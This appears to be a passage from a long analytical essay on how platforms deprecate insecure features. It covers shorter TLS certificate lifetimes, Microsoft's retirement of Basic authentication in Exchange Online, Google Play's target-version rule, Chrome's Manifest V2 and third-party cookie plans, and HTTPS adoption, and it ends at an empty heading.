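Issuers handled the first step, a 200-day limit, smoothly. DigiCert switched to 199-day certificates on 24 February, three weeks early and one day under the limit, presumably for safety. Sectigo chose 12 March as its last day for year-long certificates so that the change would fall on a weekday, and reminded customers that they could still buy one last long certificate before then (*Keeping an eye on the TLS clock*). Certificates valid for more than 200 days fell from 4.0% of new certificates in the first quarter to 0.14% in April, according to *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026 to Detect Technologies* (2026), which does not explain the remaining 0.14%.

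The step was also fairly easy, since 86.6% of new certificates already lasted 100 days or less. Long certificates probably made up a larger share of certificates in use, closer to a fifth, because a year-long certificate appears in the logs about once a year and a 90-day one about six times.

The effect on site operators is harder to judge. Anyone who bought a year-long certificate just before the deadline won't have to renew until 2027. The first of DigiCert's 199-day certificates expired in mid-September 2026, so operators who forgot to renew them have only recently started to notice.

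The 100-day limit in March 2027 will affect the 8.6% of new certificates that last between 100 and 200 days, probably including many that people renew by hand. The 47-day limit will affect nearly everyone, but Let's Encrypt plans to meet it early. Its default lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days*), and *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (Let's Encrypt, 2025) gives 2028 as the date by which it will reach 45 days. Even some automated sites will need changes, because a script that renews every 70 days works with a 90-day certificate but fails with a 64-day one.

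## Two single-company platforms: Exchange Online and Google Play

To retire password-only sign-in from Exchange Online, its hosted email service, Microsoft had to block working software that belonged to paying customers. Browser makers could wait for SHA-1 certificates to expire, but a mail program that signs in with a password will keep doing so for as long as the server accepts it. The change took more than three years, and Microsoft still hasn't finished it for programs that send mail. Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, has a gentler rule. Developers can't publish a new app or an update unless it follows the security rules of a recent Android version, but apps already on people's phones keep working. Unlike the browser makers with TLS, neither company needed its rivals to act at the same time.

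### What a bare password let attackers do

Each organisation that uses Exchange Online has a tenant, its own separate part of the service. Under Basic authentication, a mail program sends the username and password with every request. There is no step for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so anyone who guesses the password can sign in. Microsoft's replacement, Modern authentication, uses OAuth. The program sends a token instead of the password, and Microsoft can demand a second proof before it issues the token.

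Attackers usually know the username already, because it is normally an email address. In a password spray, they try a few common passwords on many accounts, which avoids the lockout that follows many failures on one account. *New tools to block legacy authentication in your organization* (Weinert and Wood, 2020) reports that more than 99% of the sprays Microsoft saw used old sign-in protocols. The Register's *Enable that MF-ing MFA* (2020) reports from a Microsoft talk that attackers broke into about 0.5% of enterprise accounts every month, or 50 in a company of 10,000 people. Of those accounts, 99.9% had no second proof of identity.

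Weinert and Wood also found 67% fewer compromises in organisations that had disabled the old protocols. Those organisations were probably more careful in other ways too, so disabling the protocols may explain only part of the difference.

Microsoft had already tried the change on its own staff. In September 2018 it disabled old sign-in methods for a small test group without trouble, then for its sales team of around 60,000. Calls started coming in that night because a telesales application relied on a single account that signed in the old way, and the change had broken the application for everyone. Microsoft reversed the change, kept 90 days of sign-in records to find other such programs, and worked with their owners one by one. The tools for building Windows also depended on the old method. By March 2019 Microsoft had disabled old sign-in for 94% of its users.

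### The dates move

Microsoft told customers about the change on 20 September 2019, in *End of support for Basic Authentication access to Exchange Online API's* (2019), and gave them almost thirteen months' notice. The deadline covered the protocols that phones and older mail programs use to fetch mail, and a tool for running administrative scripts. A year earlier, Microsoft had set the same deadline for Exchange Web Services (EWS), which many business applications use.

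The pandemic interrupted this plan, as it did the browser makers' switch-off of old TLS versions. In April 2020, Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2020) moved the deadline to the second half of 2021 for tenants that still used Basic authentication. In February 2021, Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2021) dropped the date but committed Microsoft to giving at least twelve months' notice before it blocked any protocol that a customer was using. In September 2021, Microsoft set a new date of 1 October 2022, which it kept to.

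SMTP AUTH, the protocol through which programs and devices send mail, had a separate timetable:

| Announced | Basic authentication for other protocols | Basic authentication for SMTP AUTH |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Ends 13 October 2020 | Exempt |
| April 2020 | Ends in the second half of 2021 where in use | Exempt |
| February 2021 | No date for protocols in use | Exempt where in use |
| September 2021 | Switch-off starts 1 October 2022 | Exempt where in use |
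| September 2022 | Customers can re-enable it until the end of December | Exempt where in use |
| April 2024 | Already ended | Ends September 2025 |
| June 2025 | Already ended | Ends between 1 March and 30 April 2026 |
| January 2026 | Already ended | Off by default from the end of December 2026, with a final date to be announced in the second half of 2027 |

### Starting with customers who wouldn't notice

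Greg Taylor, who ran the project at Microsoft, described its methods in an October 2022 talk. At the start, about 70 million accounts in about 4 million tenants used Basic authentication, according to Taylor, in *Turning things off is harder than it looks*. Many other tenants had it switched on without using it, which gave attackers a way to test passwords and gave the customers nothing. Taylor's team could protect those tenants without breaking anything, so it worked in roughly this order:

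1. Every 30 minutes, an automated job counted Basic authentication logins for each tenant and protocol.
2. The team disabled Basic authentication in tenants whose other security settings already blocked it. This tested the process, and nobody turned it back on.
3. It moved on to tenants with no recorded use. Microsoft had promised them 30 days' notice.
4. Where a tenant used some protocols but not others, the team disabled the unused ones.

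By October 2022 the Exchange team had finished turning off Basic authentication for millions of tenants. The postponements delayed protection only for customers who were still using it, because those who had never needed it were protected early.

The team counted requests as well as users because an account that logs in 10,000 times a day is normally a program that may be doing something vital. Counting only users would give it the same weight as one person's phone.

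A lot of the remaining Basic authentication use came from software that already supported Modern authentication. In Outlook for Windows, a setting in each tenant controlled whether Outlook used it, and the setting was off by default in tenants created before August 2017. In the tenants that had left it off, 96% of the Outlook versions connecting were recent enough to use Modern authentication, so Microsoft turned it on for them. Basic authentication through Outlook fell by at least half within four weeks, with very few complaints.

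New iPhones were also signing in the old way, because their owners had copied the settings from their previous phones. Apple changed its software so that the phone used the stored password once to obtain a token, then deleted the password. Millions of devices switched this way. Practical 365's *Four-Year Campaign to Eradicate Basic Authentication* adds that Google put a button in its Gmail app for users whose organisation had blocked the old method.

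Microsoft also had to be careful about when during a login it refused access. An older way to block a protocol checked the password before denying access to the mailbox, and its error message differed from the one for a wrong password. An attacker could therefore confirm a guessed password and try it elsewhere. The project's own switch refused the request before checking the password.

### Outages as a warning

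Taylor had trouble reaching small customers. Tenants with up to 100 users accounted for about a third of the remaining use, and they rarely have technical staff. Microsoft officially announces changes in the Message Center, a list of notices for administrators. According to Practical 365, only about half of large tenants read these notices, and the share falls as tenants get smaller. Administrators were far more likely to read the page that lists current faults, so Microsoft began posting there too. It also included each tenant's usage figures in its notices.

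In early 2022 the team tried deliberate outages, which engineers often call brownouts. It turned off Basic authentication for particular protocols for 36 hours, then turned it back on. Administrators could restore it sooner with a self-service tool. In the first week the team did this to 20,000 tenants, and nobody seemed to notice. It then expanded until some customers noticed, and eventually ran about 1.5 million of these outages. Only a tiny share of customers restored Basic authentication early.

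A brownout reaches people who don't read notices, and it shows an administrator which programs will fail while the failure is still temporary. It also helped Microsoft predict the effects of the final switch-off. Taylor suspected that attackers using stolen passwords were behind some of the logins that nobody missed.

### The switch-off, with one extension

In May 2022 Microsoft told customers that it would grant no exceptions after October. Four months later, it relaxed this policy in *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022). From 1 October it would select tenants at random, warn each one seven days ahead and disable basic authentication. Customers could turn it back on once for each protocol, but only until the end of December. They could also ask in September for Microsoft to leave it on for particular protocols through the end of December.

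About 20,000 customers did so. By the second half of October, Taylor's team had switched off about three quarters of the tenants due that month, and about 30,000 had re-enabled something. Use had fallen by well over half, and Exchange Online was refusing about 30 million requests an hour.

Practical 365 reports a much smaller figure from a later talk by Taylor, in which he said 0.05% of tenants had asked for an extension. The 20,000 requests in September alone would be 0.5% of the original 4 million tenants, so the 0.05% figure must refer to a different group or stage of the project. Even the larger figures suggest that most remaining users could manage without Basic authentication.

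Some of the customers who couldn't move off Basic authentication badly needed it. One ambulance service received its patient pickup instructions by email, through a program that used IMAP, an older protocol. When Microsoft disabled Basic authentication for IMAP, the crews got no messages until the administrators found the cause and turned it back on. The disruption would have been much worse if they had not been able to reverse the change immediately.

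Re-enabling differed from the earlier postponements because it helped only the customers who asked, and it ended on the same date for all of them. In January 2023 Microsoft withdrew the tool and began the permanent shutdown. Practical 365 dates the end of the campaign to July 2023, when use was close to zero. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online* now states that nobody, including Microsoft's support staff, can turn Basic authentication back on. The deprecation is complete by the definition used for the other protocols, and it finished a little over two years later than first announced.

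### Why SMTP is still waiting

Office scanners and printers that email documents generally sign in through SMTP AUTH. Taylor explained that the devices' software is built into the hardware, and that many owners could get Modern authentication only by buying a new device. The methods that worked for Outlook and iPhones would not help with a scanner whose manufacturer will never update it.

Leaving SMTP enabled carried risk. The Register reports that accounts with SMTP enabled had about a 7% chance of compromise, compared with 0.5% for enterprise accounts in general. This correlation doesn't show that SMTP caused the compromises, but a thief with a working SMTP password can at least send mail in the victim's name.

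In April 2024 Microsoft's *Exchange Online to retire Basic auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024) set the first end date for Basic auth, September 2025, and ruled out exceptions. Customers with old devices could send email through a different Microsoft service or through an Exchange server on their own premises. In June 2025 Microsoft moved the removal to March and April 2026 and added, "Expect no further delays beyond this date."

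Then on 27 January 2026, 33 days before the first rejections were due, Microsoft's *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026) replaced the planned removal with a change to the default setting. At the end of December 2026, Microsoft will turn off Basic authentication for SMTP in existing tenants, but administrators will be able to turn it back on. Microsoft will announce the final removal date in the second half of 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) says Microsoft had earlier postponed the removal from September 2025 because of customer pushback. One consultant who commented on the January post was glad for customers with old systems, but complained that Microsoft kept changing such plans hours before important meetings about them.

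The December date still stood on 3 December 2026, when *Keep scan to email working when Microsoft switches off basic SMTP*, a guide from the British IT company fromIT, was advising firms to prepare for it. Most firms that need the old method will presumably turn it back on. Unlike the 2022 extension, the January announcement doesn't limit how long they can keep it, so the minimum security requirement won't rise for those that do. The change will still protect customers who have stopped using SMTP AUTH and forgotten about it, though Microsoft had already disabled it in millions of tenants that never used it.

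The SMTP deprecation will remain stalled until Microsoft names a date and keeps it. Administrators who have ignored every SMTP deadline since 2024 have so far lost nothing, and each postponement makes the next date less believable, especially after Microsoft promised no further delays.

### How an Android app chooses its own security rules

Every Android app declares a target version, the Android version its developer built and tested it for. When an app runs on a version newer than its target, Android keeps many older behaviours for that app so that it doesn't break.

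Some of those behaviours are security rules. Apps that target Android 6.0, released in 2015, or later must ask the user before using the camera, contacts or location, and the user can refuse. An app that targets 5.1 gets every permission it lists when the user installs it, even on a much newer phone, although the user can withdraw a permission later in the settings. The developer of a spying app could therefore avoid the new prompts by declaring an old target. This resembles a protocol fallback in which the less trustworthy side picks the version.

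Before 2018 developers had little reason to target newer versions of Android. In *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps*, Mutchler, Safaei and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,232,696 free apps collected between May 2012 and December 2015. They found that 93% of current apps targeted an out-of-date version, by 686 days on average. They also found that 79% of apps already targeted an out-of-date version when developers uploaded them, so neglect of old apps doesn't explain the lag. The study also examined seven Android security improvements that targeting an old version disabled.

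Developers who raise an app's target have to test it against each changed behaviour and often rewrite parts of it, while most of the benefit goes to the user. Some developers had a stronger motive to wait. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied the move to Android 6.0 and found that developers tended to delay it if their apps asked for more permissions than necessary.

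### Google's yearly rule

Google announced in December 2017, in Cunningham's *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*, that apps would have to target a recent version of Android. New apps had to target at least Android 8.0, then a year old, from August 2018, and updates to existing apps had to do the same from November 2018. The minimum would rise every year after that. In 2025 it rose to Android 15 on 31 August, and developers could ask for an extension to 1 November.

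The rule initially did not affect apps that nobody updated, so new users could still install them. Google announced a change in April 2022 in Vitaldevara's *Expanding Play's Target Level API Requirements to Strengthen User Security*. If an app's target falls more than about two years behind the latest Android release, Google Play hides the app from new users whose phones run a newer Android version than it targets. Previous users can still find and reinstall it, and people with older phones can still get it. The change could affect many apps, since the analytics company Pixalate counted roughly 870,000 on Google Play in 2022 that had gone two years without an update.

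Play's rules don't cover apps installed from elsewhere, so Google later added a limit to Android itself. Android 14, released in 2023, blocks the installation of apps that target versions older than Android 6.0, because malware authors were using old targets to avoid the permission prompts. Android 15 raised that limit to 7.0. The limit lags behind the store's, by about eight years for Android 15, and apps already on a phone stay installed after an upgrade.

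Targeting a recent Android version doesn't guarantee a secure app either. Apps that target Android 9 or later block unencrypted web traffic by default, but developers can change this in a settings file. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman et al., 2021) examined 1,335,322 apps from Google Play and found 99,212 such files. Of the apps with custom settings, 88.87% had weaker security than the default.

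That sounds like a failure of the rule, but developers mostly write such a file because they want something the default forbids. The apps that weakened their settings come to about 6.6% of the total:

99,212 × 0.8887 ÷ 1,335,322 ≈ 0.066.

The rest kept the defaults for whatever version they targeted, and the yearly rule improves those defaults even if the developer knows nothing about encryption. But a higher target doesn't fix mistakes in a developer's own code, such as faulty checks of a server's certificate. Oltrogge and colleagues also checked 15,000 apps for this fault and found it in 5,511 recently published ones.

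### A single switch-off or a yearly rule

In Exchange Online, customers bore most of the burden. An organisation had to replace or reconfigure every program that signed in the old way, including programs whose makers had gone out of business, or lose its email connection. Google put the burden on developers, who have to do some work every year to keep publishing. Users are affected only when an app they want disappears from the store because its developer has stopped doing this work.

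Microsoft and Google also treated abandoned software differently. When Microsoft switched off a protocol, abandoned programs that relied on it stopped connecting on the same day as everything else that used it, which raised the minimum security level for the whole service. Google's rule raises the minimum only for software entering the store. An abandoned Android app keeps its old privileges on phones that already have it, perhaps for as long as the phone lasts, so these apps disappear only as people replace their phones or delete them. Shorter certificate lifetimes also don't affect certificates already in use, but those all expire within a known period, unlike installed apps.

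Google's dates are much easier to plan around because a developer who knows this year's minimum can guess next year's. Microsoft moved its deadline from 2020 to 2021, then withdrew it, then set a new one for 2022. Part of the reason is probably that missing Microsoft's deadline had worse consequences. A developer who misses Google's can't publish an update for a while, but people's phones keep working. A customer who missed Microsoft's could lose a working ambulance dispatch system, so Microsoft faced much more pressure to postpone.

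Microsoft has learned from the experience and is now retiring EWS altogether in the same sequence, as Carius describes in *EWS Einstellung im M365 Admin Center*. It turned the service off for a day at a time from early 2026, has blocked it since 1 October unless an administrator sets an exception, and plans to end it for good in April 2027. Carius notes that Microsoft repeatedly postponed the date, partly because its own replacement lacked functions such as backup, but thinks the date now looks firm.

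Google's yearly rule applies to every update, even one that only fixes a security flaw, a drawback that a single switch-off avoids. To repair one line of code in an old app, a developer first has to bring the whole app up to the current target. That might take weeks, and in the meantime users keep the flawed version. If an app is barely maintained, the rule can make the fix so much work that it never comes.

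## Two Chrome deprecations: Manifest V2 and third-party cookies

Google controls the Chrome browser much as it controls Google Play, so it can end support for an old feature by shipping an update without it. It did this to Manifest V2, the older interface for browser extensions, which stopped working for ordinary users in July 2025, two and a half years after Google's first deadline. In 2020 Google promised to remove third-party cookies, which let advertising companies follow people across websites, but it postponed the removal three times and then abandoned it. Google presented both changes as protection for users. Critics of both objected that Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, stood to gain.

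### What Manifest V3 changed

Extensions are small programs that add features to a browser, such as a password manager or an ad blocker. Each one includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs and the version of the interface it uses. Google began the move to a new manifest version in October 2018 with the post *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default*, which reported that Chrome's store held more than 180,000 extensions and that nearly half of Chrome's desktop users actively used them.

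Under Manifest V2 (V2), an extension could download code from its maker's server and run it. Google could inspect the package a developer uploaded to the store, but not the code that arrived later. A developer could therefore turn a harmless extension into a malicious one without submitting an update for review. Manifest V3 (V3) bans remotely hosted code and, as *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) explains, blocks functions that run ordinary text as code.

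The more controversial change affected ad blockers. Suppose a news page tries to load a banner from an advertising company. Under V2, this happened:

1. The browser paused the request and passed its details to the ad blocker.
2. The ad blocker's own code examined the request, using whatever logic its developer had written.
3. The ad blocker cancelled the request or let it through.

Under V3, the ad blocker gives the browser a list of rules in advance, such as "block everything from this address". The browser then applies the rules, so the ad blocker's code no longer decides each case.

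The security argument is that an extension able to intercept every request can also spy on it or redirect it, and most users can't tell which extensions do. With rule lists, an ad blocker can do much of its job without seeing which pages the user visits.

V3 did not stop malicious extensions, though. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024) collected 517 malicious V2 extensions and converted them to V3 by following the official instructions. Of these, 290 (56%) could work under V3 after adding one manifest declaration that specifies which of the extension's files web pages may load. This shows what attackers could do if they converted their extensions, not how many users they would reach. But *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* found attackers who had adapted to V3 and were using it to steal data and redirect users.

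### The case against rule lists

V3 limits the number and complexity of the rules an extension can submit, and the browser evaluates them by its own logic. An ad blocker can therefore use only the kinds of rules Google supports. If advertisers find a way around those, the ad blocker's developer can't simply write new code to inspect requests differently.

Developers objected as soon as they saw the plan. In *Manifest V3* (2019), a discussion among extension developers, one participant said they wanted to keep filtering scripts because they had caught malware from legitimate websites with compromised advertising networks. Another, Jason Pascucci, called the plan a proposal to "intentionally add defects" and argued that it would undermine trust in Chrome itself.

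Another objection is that V3 removed only the old interface's ability to block requests, which ad blockers needed. An extension with the right permissions can still watch traffic, so it could still spy on users. The ban on remote code helps somewhat, because the spying code has to be in the package that Google reviews.

Some evidence supports Google's account. Ad blockers rely on shared lists of addresses to block, and *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that mistakes in those lists could persist for weeks or months because so few people maintained the lists. Google also changed V3 in response to complaints. Andrey Meshkov, chief technology officer of the ad-blocking company AdGuard, praised the browser teams for listening and was "very hopeful" about the new platform.

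Google's motive is hard to determine from outside, since a change can both improve security and help the company sell advertising. Firefox is evidence that a browser maker can tighten other rules for extensions without weakening ad blockers. Mozilla's version of V3 still lets extensions inspect traffic live, and uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, still works fully in Firefox. By keeping this ability, Mozilla accepted the risk that some extensions would abuse it.

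### From the first proposal to the switch-off

Google first closed the Chrome Web Store to new V2 extensions, starting with public ones in January 2022 and private ones in June 2022. Existing extensions kept working. Google originally planned to disable them in January 2023, but paused that timetable after developers complained that moving to V3 was difficult. In November 2023, Google announced in *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* that it had addressed their concerns.

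The new plan was to start disabling V2 extensions in Chrome's test versions as early as June 2024. In June, users of those versions saw only warnings. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* records what followed:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google began disabling V2 extensions in the ordinary version of Chrome, and users could turn them back on |
| March 2025 | Chrome disabled them for everyone by default, still with the option to turn them back on |
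| July 2025 | Users could no longer turn them back on |
| Chrome 139 | Companies lost their exemption, all at once |
| 31 August 2026 | Google removed the remaining V2 extensions from the store |

Each step reached people who had ignored the previous one. When Chrome disabled an extension, it sent the user to the store, which recommended V3 alternatives. Microsoft had used similar steps in Exchange Online, where customers could temporarily restore password sign-in. But Chrome's warnings often reached users rather than the developers of V2 extensions, so Google needed users to find a replacement or press the developer for one.

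Some technical users kept V2 extensions running through obscure settings in Chromium, the open-source code Chrome is built on. According to *Dropping Manifest V2 Extensions*, Chromium 150 removed one of these settings, and version 151 was due to remove at least two more.

Google needed rival browser makers to act with it to retire old versions of TLS, but not to retire Manifest V2. Several rivals build on Chromium and inherited the decision. Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses* reports that Opera emailed developers that Chromium was "completely removing support" for V2 and that they should update their extensions. Neowin expected Microsoft's Edge to follow. Brave, also based on Chromium, has built-in ad blocking that applies the same shared lists directly, so its users don't need an extension for it. People who wanted the old ad blockers could switch to Firefox.

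### How a third-party cookie follows someone

A cookie is a short piece of text, often an identifying number, that a website stores in the browser and receives back on the next visit. Shops use cookies to remember what is in a customer's basket. A third-party cookie comes from a site other than the one the user is visiting.

Suppose a shoe shop and a newspaper both use the same advertising company on their websites. When someone visits the shop's site, the browser loads a small item from the advertising company, which stores the number 8421 in the browser. The next day the same person opens the newspaper's site, and the browser loads an advert from the same company and sends back 8421. The company can then tell that one browser visited both sites, and it can show the reader an advert for shoes. If the company has adverts on thousands of sites, it can build a detailed record of what that person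 reads and buys.

Safari and Firefox already restricted third-party tracking cookies by default when Google made its promise in January 2020. Google thought simply blocking them was a mistake. Justin Schuh, who ran engineering for Chrome, argued in the Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) that blocking would cost ad-funded websites their income and push advertisers towards fingerprinting. Fingerprinting recognises a browser by details such as its fonts and screen size, which users can't change as easily as they can delete a cookie.

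Google's alternative was the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would let advertisers do much of the same work without following individuals. With Topics, the browser would infer a few broad interests from the user's recent history and share some of them with advertisers. With Protected Audience, the browser itself would run the auction that decides whether to show the reader an advert for the shoe shop. Another tool would report whether people who saw an advert later bought the product, with random noise added to the data.

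Schuh planned to phase out third-party cookies within two years, but only once these tools had met the needs of "users, publishers, and advertisers". That condition gave businesses that depended on cookies a say in the timing.

### The date that stayed two years away

Google changed its plan five times:

| Announced | New plan |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Phase out cookies between mid-2023 and late 2023 |
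| July 2022 | Start in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Start in early 2025, if the UK competition regulator agreed |
| July 2024 | Keep cookies, but ask every user to choose |
| April 2025 | Keep cookies and don't ask |

In *An updated timeline for Privacy Sandbox milestones*, published in June 2021, Goel (2021) called for more time for public discussion, talks with regulators and changes by publishers. Google had already tested FLoC, a replacement for third-party cookies that sorted people into groups by their browsing. Digital rights campaigners warned that FLoC would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting, according to Fortune (2024), and Google later replaced it with Topics.

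Google delayed the removal again because companies wanted more time to test the tools, as its *Expanding testing for the Privacy Sandbox for the Web* explained. Each of Google's first three announcements put the end of third-party cookies two years away or slightly more. An advertising company that did nothing in 2020 was therefore in much the same position in 2022, and had saved the cost of preparing. By spring 2024, 39% of the 46 marketers surveyed in Digiday's *Google delays third-party cookie demise yet again* expected the removal in the second quarter of 2025 or later.

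### Why the competition regulator stepped in

Google runs Chrome, sells advertising space on its own sites, and provides the technology other sites use to sell theirs. Removing third-party cookies would have taken an important source of information about people from its competitors, while Google would still have had a great deal from people's use of its own services.

In autumn 2020 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), received complaints about this, including one from a campaign group now called Movement for an Open Web, and it opened an investigation in January 2021. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) sets out three main concerns. Google might keep tracking abilities it took from others. By moving functions such as advertising auctions into Chrome, it could influence the results in ways outsiders couldn't check. And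 Chrome's users might get too little choice about how Google and others used their data.

The CMA also objected to how Google had announced the change. Google had shown that it was determined to remove cookies within two years, while publishers and advertising companies didn't know what would replace them. The CMA thought these announcements were themselves likely to be an abuse of a dominant position. Other browser makers had treated an early, firm date as helpful to everyone who had to prepare, but such a date from a dominant company can also hurt its competitors before anything has changed, for example if their customers start to leave.

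The CMA never ruled that Google had broken the law. Instead, in February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments, which were to last six years. Google applied them to Chrome worldwide. Among other things, Google agreed to:

- avoid designing the new tools in a way that favoured its own advertising business;
- remove the old functions for itself as well as for others;
- stop combining certain kinds of user data to target adverts;
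- test the tools with the CMA's involvement and publish the results;
- accept a monitoring trustee approved by the CMA;
- wait at least 60 days before removing cookies, so that the CMA could reopen its investigation and impose temporary orders if it still had concerns.

The last of these gave the CMA a way to stop the removal. The CMA did not oppose the removal itself, and it worked closely with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, which wanted third-party cookies gone. But it feared that without oversight, advertisers' spending would become even more concentrated on Google. Google replied that the tools would protect privacy and keep free websites in business, and it offered the commitments without admitting wrongdoing.

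### What the tests found

In January 2024 Google switched off third-party cookies for a random 1% of Chrome users, or about 30 million people, according to Silicon UK's *Google Delays Removal Of Third-Party Cookies, Again*. Three quarters of that traffic had the new tools, and the rest had neither the tools nor the cookies. Google also labelled a larger group of browsers that still had cookies, so that companies could practise bidding without them. Advertising companies then compared their results with those from ordinary browsers.

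The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports that publishers earned around 30% less each time they showed an advert without cookies, even with the new tools. Companies that specialise in advertising products people have already looked at seemed to lose more. There was some evidence that Google's own sites would lose less than its business placing adverts on other sites, but YouTube's losses were within the range that other advertising companies saw. Google's search adverts did better.

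The CMA warned against taking the 30% as a forecast. Only some of the industry took part, and Google improved the tools afterwards. In the larger group, companies bidding without cookies could also be competing against others that still used them, which may have exaggerated the losses.

Many testers expected better results once everyone had to use the new tools. But companies had little reason to invest in the tools while cookies still worked, and Google had promised not to remove cookies until the tools were good enough. The usual way out of such a deadlock is to set a firm date, but Google had already moved its date twice and had to satisfy the CMA before it could keep a new one.

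### Keeping the cookies and retiring the replacements

In July 2024 Google announced in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* that it would let users choose instead of removing third-party cookies (Chavez, 2024). Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge of the project, acknowledged that the change needed a lot of work and would affect everyone involved in online advertising. Stephen Bonner, the ICO's deputy commissioner, said the office was "disappointed" because it had always thought blocking the cookies would be good for consumers (ICO, 2024).

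Nine months later Google dropped the planned prompt too. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) cited "divergent perspectives" among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers, along with changes in technology and regulation since 2019. Users can still block third-party cookies in Chrome's settings, and Chrome blocks them by default in Incognito mode.

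In October 2025 Google retired Topics, Protected Audience and most of the other tools because few companies used them. It kept a handful, including CHIPS, which gives a third party a separate cookie for each site. With CHIPS, the advertising company in the example above could recognise a returning visitor to the shoe shop but couldn't tell that the same person also read the newspaper.

Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months before Google retired the tools. Most of the tools had only a handful of users, whose activity was already falling. About half of the sites used CHIPS, a more private kind of cookie, but 75% still used ordinary third-party cookies, so the minimum privacy standard did not rise.

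The CMA released Google from its commitments on the day Google retired the tools. All fifteen organisations that responded to its consultation opposed the release. Several pointed out that Google could change its mind again, or restrict tracking more gradually, without supervision. The CMA (2025) replied that its concerns had depended on the plan to remove cookies, which Google had dropped, and that it could investigate again if necessary. Movement for an Open Web called the decision "a victory for the Open Web", according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

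This shows that competition law can favor keeping a harmful feature over removing it. Google had to accept testing, reporting and a waiting period to remove third-party cookies, which harmed privacy, and it was released from all of these by keeping them. The CMA was doing its job of protecting competition, but a dominant company that is unsure about an unpopular security change may find it easier to drop the change than to satisfy a regulator. Makers of popular MCP clients could face the same choice if they also sell tools that compete with the servers they cut off.

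### Why Google finished one and dropped the other

V3 was far from perfect but usable, since most kinds of extension could move to it and even ad blockers could work in a weaker form. The cookie replacements would have cut publishers' income sharply, at least in the versions companies tested. Google had also set a harder condition for removing cookies, because it had promised to satisfy advertisers as well as users. It delayed V3 in response to extension developers, but it never made switching off V2 depend on ad blockers keeping all their powers.

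The two deprecations also affected very different groups. The end of V2 mostly hurt extension developers, who had to rewrite their software, and users of ad blockers. They complained loudly, but most of them weren't losing money. Publishers and advertising companies stood to lose a lot of money from the end of third-party cookies, and they could complain to a regulator with the power to intervene. Google had made no comparable commitments about extensions.

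Google's own interests probably mattered as well. Weaker ad blockers could only help its advertising business, while the cookie plan threatened part of that business and brought years of supervision. The outcome fits the cynical explanation that Google finished the change that made it money and abandoned the one that didn't, but it also fits the simpler explanation that only one replacement worked well enough. The CMA's concern complicates the cynical explanation, because removing cookies might have strengthened Google against its competitors even while it lost some revenue. Two cases can't separate these explanations, especially when all the differences between the cases favored completing the Manifest V2 change.

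Google did tighten the rules for third-party cookies slightly. The 2020 post that promised to remove them also announced that, from later that year, Chrome would treat any cookie without a SameSite label as first-party only and would require an encrypted connection for cookies labeled for third-party use. Developers could keep using third-party cookies by adding the label, so the change did not threaten their advertising income.

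## Plain HTTP and unsigned DNS

Google could end Manifest V2 by shipping a browser without it. Nobody has that kind of control over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, or DNS, the system that turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address. Both went into use with no protection against tampering and later gained a secure form that works alongside the old one. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, is now used for nearly all visits to public websites, but DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS, still covers fewer than one in ten domain names.

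### How most of the web came to encrypt

Anyone who controls part of the network between a browser and a website can read or change a page sent over plain HTTP. HTTPS sends the same messages through TLS. The IETF published HTTPS in 2000, but Bucknall and colleagues recount that for years it was used mostly on payment pages, where card industry rules required it. Adopting it meant buying a certificate and completing a difficult set-up, and other sites lost almost nothing by staying on HTTP. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS at all.

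The share of page loads using HTTPS grew faster than the share of sites using it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for around 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. A few very large sites account for much of what people open, so their adoption of HTTPS raised the figure before many small sites had switched.

Let's Encrypt began offering the public free, automated certificates at the end of 2015, which removed most of the cost of encrypting a site. The US government's order covered federal sites, and browser makers gave other sites a reason to switch by reserving features for encrypted pages. Mozilla announced in April 2015 that Firefox would eventually offer new features only to secure sites. The main browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over encrypted connections, and in April 2016 Chrome stopped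 giving unencrypted pages the user's location.

Reserving a new feature for HTTPS breaks nothing, because no existing page depends on it. Withdrawing an old one, such as location, from plain HTTP breaks some pages, but people can still reach the site. However, this method puts no pressure on sites that need none of the reserved features.

Google's "Not Secure" label in Chrome's address bar reached those sites too, in steps:

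| From | Pages that Chrome labelled "Not Secure" |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | HTTP pages that ask for a password or card number |
| October 2017 | Also HTTP pages where the user types something in, and every HTTP page in Incognito mode |
| July 2018 | Every HTTP page |

These pressures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Most page loads in Chrome already used HTTPS when Google labelled every HTTP page, so that last step probably did more to speed up the remaining sites' move to HTTPS than to start the shift.

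### The visits that stayed unencrypted

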